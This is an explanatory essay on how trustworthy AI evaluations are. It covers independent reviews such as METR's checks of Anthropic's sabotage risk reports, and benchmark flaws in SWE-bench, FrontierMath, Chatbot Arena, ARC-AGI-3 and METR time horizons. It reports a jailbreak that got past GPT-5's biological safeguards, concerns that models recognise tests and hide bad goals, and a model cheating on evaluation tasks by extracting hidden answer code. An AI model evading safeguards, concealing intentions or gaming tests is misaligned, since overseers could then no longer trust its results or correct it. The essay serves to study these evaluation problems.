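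Epoch suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a better harness or let the model use more computing power on each problem, and the two sets of problems differed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and ran with less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use.

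OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power, but the higher score got the attention. A customer who bought access to o3 in April because of the 25% score would have received a model that scored much lower. Epoch's test revealed the difference but didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Someone would have had to run the same version of o3 with the same harness on the same problems to find out how much of the gap came from who did the testing.

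### Faults that developers acknowledge

An outsider's finding is easier to interpret when the developer accepts it, because both sides agree that the fault exists. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document published with the model, reports one such finding. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk that GPT-5 would help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to non-public information about the safeguards, found several ways to get the model itself to answer dangerous requests. OpenAI's separate monitor caught the answers in all but one case. The remaining jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the document.

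OpenAI didn't change its overall conclusion, arguing that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and lost their account. But the institute had found a weakness that OpenAI's own testing had missed. METR's exercises inside the companies produced similar results. *Updates* (2026) describes "several novel vulnerabilities" in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and a number of new ones in OpenAI's.

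A company that hired another two skilled attackers might have found the same faults, so these discoveries don't show that finding them required independence. But those attackers would have reported to the company, and the public might never have heard about the faults.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Most outside tests produce new measurements. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a different kind of comparison, because METR started from the company's own written argument and then judged whether the evidence supported it. It could see material that the public couldn't. Its first three reviews reached these verdicts:

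| Date | What Anthropic concluded | METR's verdict | METR's main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low risk of sabotage | Agreed | Anthropic was too confident that it would notice hidden motives |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 poses a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage | Agreed | Weak tests of the model's motives and little evidence of the limits of its abilities |
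| May 2026 | There is a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed, but not on the strength of the report | Anthropic relied on a poor survey of its staff |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released two reviews of their argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, one internal and one by METR. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that each of the nine routes to catastrophe Anthropic had considered added little risk, and thought the company's redactions were reasonable.

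METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its own report. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pressured the model to make its written reasoning look better than it was. Such pressure could teach a model to stop mentioning bad intentions without giving them up. Anthropic first replied that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

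Anthropic and METR still disagreed about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognizing a test might not be complex. Training could have taught the model to do it without writing out any reasoning, and the model might then behave well during Anthropic's tests without showing why. METR thought this was unlikely to matter much in a model as limited as Opus 4, so it still accepted the conclusion.

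METR couldn't check everything Anthropic told it. It had no way to directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models. It also wanted to catch any misstatements in Anthropic's answers to METR's list of assumptions by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who contradicted nothing important, so the interviews provided little support for the full list of answers.

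The published review also understates METR's influence. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them before the final version, which lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. A review should work this way, but a reader who compares only the finished documents will see two parties who mostly agree, not how much the developer had to change.

By March 2026, METR was less comfortable, and in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) it rated its agreement with one of Anthropic's four central claims as "Uncertain". The claim was that Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to succeed in hiding bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR pointed to mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, such as cheating on tasks, and suspected there might be more. It also noted that Anthropic's main evidence about what the model couldn't do was a small survey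 of its own employees.

Anthropic privately told METR two things that its own report left out, which eased one of METR's concerns and raised another. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had looked at those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then softened its objection. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The true score was probably lower than the published one, which was slightly reassuring about the model, but the faults made METR slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

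METR's agreement in March depended partly on events after Anthropic finished its tests. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but no one deciding whether to release the model would have had it.

The May review is the clearest example of a reviewer accepting a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. Anthropic had used the staff survey to help show that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR criticised the survey's wording, small sample and coarse answer options, and also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a hypothetical survey of 15 people, one such mistake would shift the result by almost 7 percentage points in the company's favour. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been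 its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated an important field, also supported it.

In these three reviews, an independent reader found the developer's reasoning weaker than the developer did, but did not find its conclusion wrong. Anthropic may have been right for somewhat poor reasons, or METR may have been reluctant to contradict a company it hoped to work with again. METR published enough of its objections to make the second explanation less likely, and nothing that has happened since shows that the three conclusions were false. But because a catastrophe was unlikely either way, its absence is almost no evidence about whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

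According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the blog rud.is, Anthropic later raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but sounded less sure of it. METR's criticism may have contributed, but the models had also improved, so the change can't be credited to outside review alone.

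### When the outsider's number is higher

METR's 5 November review came closest to contradicting Anthropic. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. If it reaches that threshold, Anthropic is supposed to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

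METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled covered all causes combined. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models the company hadn't released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

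The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 therefore comes mostly from the data. Anthropic had the same scores and could have done the same calculation. METR's independence mattered more for what it was willing to conclude and publish. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her own reading of the report, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, though, so Anthropic's conclusion in August and METR's in October could both have been right at the time.

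The cause of the speed-up is much less certain than its size. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Infobae notes that employees in informal polls had put their own gains as high as 12 times, but that METR considered this very weak evidence because they had answered with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the company's. METR's outside estimate was far more cautious than the employees' own. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

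### Comparing many models at once

Single cases get attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often outsiders and developers disagree. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published alongside their models with 183 evaluations from after release, and also interviewed developers. On subjects such as bias and harmful content, the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas had declined over time. Outside evaluations were broader and more rigorous.

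The study examines which subjects developers and outsiders cover. It doesn't compare their scores for the same model, so it can't show that developers' figures are inflated. It does support a simpler version of the first claim, that outsiders find things partly because they look where developers don't. But only developers can say with authority where their training data came from or what a model cost to build, and in interviews they admitted that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators demanded them.

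### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence for the second claim, about who chooses and pays the evaluator, is better but comes from outside AI. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measures emissions and reports them to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally the factory chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

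Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system, leaving 240 under the old one. For the first group, they changed four things:

- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
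- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, meant to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Other engineers revisited a random sample of the factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many reported readings were just under the limit. Auditors seemed to be choosing numbers to satisfy the regulator, and some may not have measured anything.

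Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was breaking the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the factories in the new one. This is strong evidence that the auditors' behaviour depended on the rules for each job, and that the trial did not merely attract more honest people.

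The factories also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that now received accurate reports.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show which of them mattered. It may have been enough that factories no longer picked their auditors. Or the auditors might have been just as honest with the factories still paying them, as long as they knew an engineer might repeat their work the next week. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, but its effect is still hard to isolate because other things may have changed between the two years. The package as a whole worked, but the trial doesn't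 show that moving the payment to a central fund would work by itself, which is what supporters of pooled funding for AI evaluators would most like to know.

### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, professional evaluators who depended on their subjects for business gave false reports on a large scale, and gave far fewer when the rules changed. People who evaluate AI are probably susceptible to the same pressure. The size of the effect in Gujarat can't be assumed for AI, because false reporting was normal there before the change. AI evaluation may have less false reporting to correct, since METR and the UK institute publish findings that embarrass developers.

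Smoke is also easier to measure than AI reliability. It contains a definite quantity of particles, the law sets a limit, and a second engineer can repeat the reading. Nobody has set a legal limit on how often a refund agent may make mistakes, and two honest evaluators can get different results because they use different harnesses, as happened with o3. Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare their results with. A scheme that instead paid them for agreeing with each other could discourage unusual tests that find new kinds of faults.

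Random assignment would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and enough auditors to rotate among them. There are only a few leading AI developers, and the few organisations able to examine them have different specialities. A lottery that assigned experts on biological weapons to examine an accounting agent would increase independence but reduce competence.

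Repeat checks seem the easiest part to copy. Suppose an evaluator reports results for 500 tasks and a second team reruns a random 20 on the same checkpoint. If the evaluator had misreported 10% of the results, the second team's sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. An agent's results vary from run to run, so the second team would also need the evaluator's logs to tell a false report from normal variation. The developer would have to keep the old checkpoint available for the rerun.

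The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator with the power to punish, and most AI evaluations have no such regulator behind them. Better incentives for evaluators might therefore give the public better information about AI systems without making the systems more reliable.

### Evidence on payment alone

A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds where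 S&P had the most to gain or the borrower was weakest.

Payment is a convincing explanation because both agencies were rating the same bonds and Moody's provided a comparison throughout. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and something else might have changed at S&P in 1974. Borrowers could also choose whether to buy a rating from S&P after the switch, so even here the effects of payment and selection are hard to separate.

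Medicine is a weaker comparison but has much more data. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined studies of drug and medical device research and found that manufacturer-sponsored research reported favourable results about 27% more often than other research. Bias could explain this, but so could companies sponsoring trials of products they already have reason to think will work.

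### Who pays and chooses AI evaluators

FrontierMath shows that the simplest version of the second claim, that a developer's payment prevents unwelcome results, is wrong. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owned its first 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch still published a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's.

OpenAI's funding damaged the benchmark's credibility. Epoch disclosed it only on the day OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, because its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding, and Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on being more open. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch held back a separate set to check whether it had. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but rival developers didn't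 have the same access to the problems, and outsiders had to take the agreement on trust.

METR is funded by donations, according to the Associated Press (via ETV Bharat), and takes no fee from developers for its evaluations. The companies do give it access and tokens (credit for running their models), which it also uses in its own research and engineering. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments from donors over six months. A developer can't threaten METR's income by taking its business elsewhere, but it can still refuse METR access next time.

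Donations also don't settle who chooses the reviewer. Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, decided which sections METR would examine and set the terms for redactions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose the reviewer instead. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help to appoint its board, and it may ask for an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't done so when the August report appeared, and he thought it should at least do so next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would still need Anthropic's cooperation, but the managers responsible for the report would no longer choose who checks it.

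## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

Good incentives don't help much if the evaluator's test is a poor guide to the job. A shop considering an agent that scored 90% wants to know how the agent will treat its customers. The score can mislead the shop if some tasks contain mistakes, if the model has already seen the answers, or if the model was tested with different software from what the shop will use. Even a test without these flaws may not measure what the job requires.

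### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public projects. The model gets the report and the old code, but not the tests used to check its repair. The original programmers wrote some of those tests to check their own repair, so a different repair that works just as well can fail them.

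In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 that seemed fair. The resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether progress had slowed because of limits in the models or flaws in the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts and gave each to at least six experienced engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the instructions. In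 another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do, such as repairing three faults when the instructions described one.

Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. A model that repaired every fault correctly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%, which leaves little room above 80.9% to measure further progress. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so the 16% figure doesn't cover lenient tests that let bad repairs pass.

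OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 of them broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both audits are easier to believe because they count against OpenAI's own earlier judgement.

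This time the reviewers also found tests that were too lenient. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the supervised agents did so in 4.1%. The leading score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, at most 482 tasks in the benchmark were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some incomplete repairs probably passed because the tests were weak. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

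Even in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, a benchmark's answer key can contain mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, the benchmark on which o3 got two very different scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original set.

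Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. We would expect this if the errors hurt every model about equally. For example, if a fifth of the answers in a key are wrong, two models that can solve 80% and 60% of the problems will score 64% and 48%, which keeps them in the right order but understates what both can do.

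Epoch AI has since tried a remedy that needs no answer key. For a newer collection of 68 unsolved problems, a model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Translating the problems into Lean can still introduce mistakes, and Epoch AI, which used AI to translate 18 of the 68, warns that errors may remain. This remedy suits mathematics, but it can't be used to judge whether an agent handled an angry customer well, because that can't be formally proved.

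### Models that have seen the answers

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

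OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details that a model could know only from training. All three models it questioned could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for certain tasks. Gemini did so when the only information about the task in the request was its ID number. Because GPT-5 could see the correct repair and might have revealed parts of it, another model checked the strongest examples for hints.

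This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI published no estimate. The effect could be modest. If a model remembers a fifth of the tasks and solves 95% of those, but solves 75% of the rest, it will score 79%. On a company's private code, it would solve 75%. The larger danger is that a model that has seen more of the test can outscore a better one.

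OpenAI found fewer signs that models had memorised SWE-bench Pro, and none could reproduce an original repair in full. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings, because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes during the test. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and people grade. These tasks are less at risk of exposure but cost much more, and outsiders can't check them for the kinds of faults the two audits uncovered.

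### Picking the best of many results

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions. A visitor types a request, sees two unnamed models' answers and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. Because visitors keep asking new things, a developer can't simply train on the answers.

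A developer could privately enter many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena and release only the one that did best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

Luck is part of the problem. Each score contains some chance variation, so the highest of several scores is on average too high, even if the models are identical. To show this, the researchers entered the same small model twice without telling the site. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

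LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. With the experiment's margins of about ±21 points, the best score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

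The effect of luck shrinks as a model receives more votes. The operators calculate that a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and say the gain fades as new votes come in after release. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means that visitors prefer the model about 51.6% of the time. Singh and colleagues' own simulation produced a much larger gain, but the operators object that the researchers chose its spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The operators' estimate of how much luck adds to a score is more believable.

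Developers can gain from private tests by luck, but also by learning what voters like. In a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced in April, Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised to please human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Anyone who chose the ordinary Llama 4 because of that score was relying on a test of a different model.

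Both sides had a stake in the argument. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own site. The operators said their policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that they had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025, more than they had tested for OpenAI. But Willison, who wasn't a party to the dispute, thought they hadn't addressed the central point about hidden scores in their first replies.

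Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force since 30 April 2026, a score from private tests stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena removes a model offered early on the site from the leaderboard if it differs from the one its developer later releases. These changes address most of the luck in scores from private tests and guard against a repeat of the Llama 4 case. Developers may still test several versions without disclosing the poor results, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score.

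### The software around the model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules by trial and error, and scores higher for using fewer moves. Members of the public can solve all the games.

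The difference between the scores comes mostly from what the model could remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

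| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. The effort setting has little effect with OpenAI's features on and a large effect with them off, although more effort doesn't always raise the score. Astra did worse with low effort than with none. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

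OpenAI had complained about this harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two memory features. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replies that a shared harness gives a fair comparison between developers, and it now publishes both scores.

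The two columns measure performance under different conditions. The second is more relevant to a company that will use Astra through OpenAI's products with the memory features on, while the first is closer to the situation of a company that builds its own software to work with any developer's model. Comparing one model's score from the first column with another's from the second is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet was among many that made this mistake, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Under equal conditions, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

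Neither column gives much evidence of performance in ordinary work. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Time horizons and the treatment of cheating

METR tries to express its results in terms closer to work by reporting a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The two hours refers to the expert's time, and the model may finish in ten minutes.

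As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and has people do the tasks to see how long they take. It then fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8, which gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b).

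The horizon depends on whether each run counts as a success, and that is not always obvious. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

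| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because METR had no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks after it excluded the attempts with cheating. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. It instead judged the model's capability from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

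For a customer, the usual rule of counting cheating as failure is the right one, because a company that asks for a working program has not received one if the program passes the test only by cheating. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a customer's own instructions could lead to more cheating or less.

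Even without cheating, horizon estimates are rough. In January METR (2026) put the usual margin at about a factor of two either way, and wider for the newest models because the suite had too few tasks that were hard for them. It concluded that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. The same month it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It also revised 53 existing tasks, changing the estimate of how long a person needs for 26 of them.

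### Ability at 50% and dependability at 99%

Few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong, so a 50% horizon is a measure of ability more than of reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore shows 80% horizons as well. The gap between the two depends on b, the steepness of the curve. Take two invented models that both have a 50% horizon of eight hours:

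| Required success rate | Steep curve (b = 1) | Shallow curve (b = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 99% | About 5 minutes | About 3 seconds |

The models look equal at a 50% success rate, but one can handle tasks four times as long at 80%. The bottom row is only an extrapolation, because a few hundred tasks are too few to measure performance at 99%. Still, it shows how quickly a long horizon can shrink when a job allows few mistakes.

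Part of the gap may come from errors in the task lengths. In an online discussion of METR's method, Barry pointed out that some task lengths are estimates, not timings, and that only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the time people took. If METR labels some 30-minute tasks as two-hour tasks, and some two-hour tasks as 30-minute tasks, success will seem to depend less on length than it really does, so the fitted curve will be too shallow and the 80% horizon too short.

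An 80% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Measuring consistency requires pass^k or a similar metric for each task. In DMAIC-Bench, for example, the agent solved far more tasks at least once in three attempts than it solved all three times.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether anyone can tell which results to distrust. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the same statistic doctors used for the sepsis model. Here it is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A shop whose agent scores close to 1 could send only the doubtful cases to a person, but with a score of 0.5 it would have to check everything. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that tests of agents that act on the outside world should also measure how well the agents recover from mistakes and how well people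 can control them, neither of which an accuracy score covers.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to examine how the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. It warns that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the quality it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misguided policy, and it offers a checklist for makers of new benchmarks. The checklist can prompt them to define "reasoning" before they test it, but following it doesn't establish that a model with a good score also reasons well outside the test.

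Psychologists check what a test measures by comparing its results with those of other tests. Tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). If a "customer service" benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as a mathematics benchmark, it may be measuring general ability rather than skill at customer service. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

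Rankings change from one kind of work to another. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a finding that GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics but not on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead. The length of the tasks a model can handle, called its time horizon, varies even more. METR found that horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models saw poorly. At that ratio, a model that could handle eight hours of programming could handle only 5 to 12 minutes of clicking through forms. Models have improved since, so the exact ratio may be out of date.

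The mix of tasks can reverse a ranking even within one job. Suppose agent A handles 90% of refunds correctly and 60% of cancellations, while agent B handles 70% and 85%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, B scores higher, 77.5% to 75%. In a shop where four out of five requests are refunds and the rest are cancellations, A does better, 84% to 73%. The shop would choose the wrong agent if it saw only the benchmark average, but could choose correctly if it saw the separate scores.

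### Where scores predict well

A score should carry over best when a system does the same narrow job in the new setting as in the original test. Most of the algorithms in the review of medical imaging did, and for about three-quarters of them the original score was a fair guide, though usually slightly too high. Epic's sepsis model did worse at the University of Michigan partly because the hospital needed earlier warnings.

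Scores can also predict people's preferences. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 requests. Singh and colleagues report that its correlation with Chatbot Arena is 98.6%, so a developer could use this cheap automatic test to get a good idea of how thousands of human voters would rank its model.

The same study shows how such a prediction can fail. The researchers trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but hardly improved its results on other tasks. Arena's operators reply that this doesn't prove the model would have gained as much with human voters. If they are right, ArenaHard stops predicting Arena results once a developer trains for it. If they are wrong, training on Arena data can raise a model's Arena score while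 helping little elsewhere. Either way, a high correlation among models that weren't developed with the test in mind doesn't guarantee that the test will predict the performance of one that was.

Benchmarks predict each other well too. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (April 2026), Donahue combined models' scores on other tests to predict their time horizons. Across 14 recent models, the combined scores accounted for almost 98% of the variation in time horizon (R² = 0.977). He predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR had published one. The prediction was successful, although METR's later figure of at least 16 hours is only a lower limit. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which makes any two tests agree closely across successive models. The fit is therefore weaker evidence of which of two models released in the same month is better,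 and no evidence of whether either would do a customer's work dependably.

### Ranking, screening and certifying

The evidence supports ranking models in broad bands on a particular kind of work, if they were all given the same test under the same conditions. FrontierMath's rankings stayed broadly the same after 42% of its problems were corrected, and Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 is far too large for the harness to explain. The evidence doesn't support reading much into small gaps. Chatbot Arena ranked two identical entries with four models between them, and a few memorised tasks could account for a lead of two or three points on a coding benchmark.

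For a buyer, the most defensible use of benchmark scores is screening. A company with twenty models to choose from can use published scores to pick three or four, then try those on several hundred of its own past cases. A mistake at the first stage does little harm as long as some good candidates remain. The main risk is rejecting a model because the test harness lowered its score, so when a score is surprisingly low, it is worth checking the test settings and some of the failed attempts. Models with high scores should still go through the company's own trial, where it can repeat each case and see what the failures look like.

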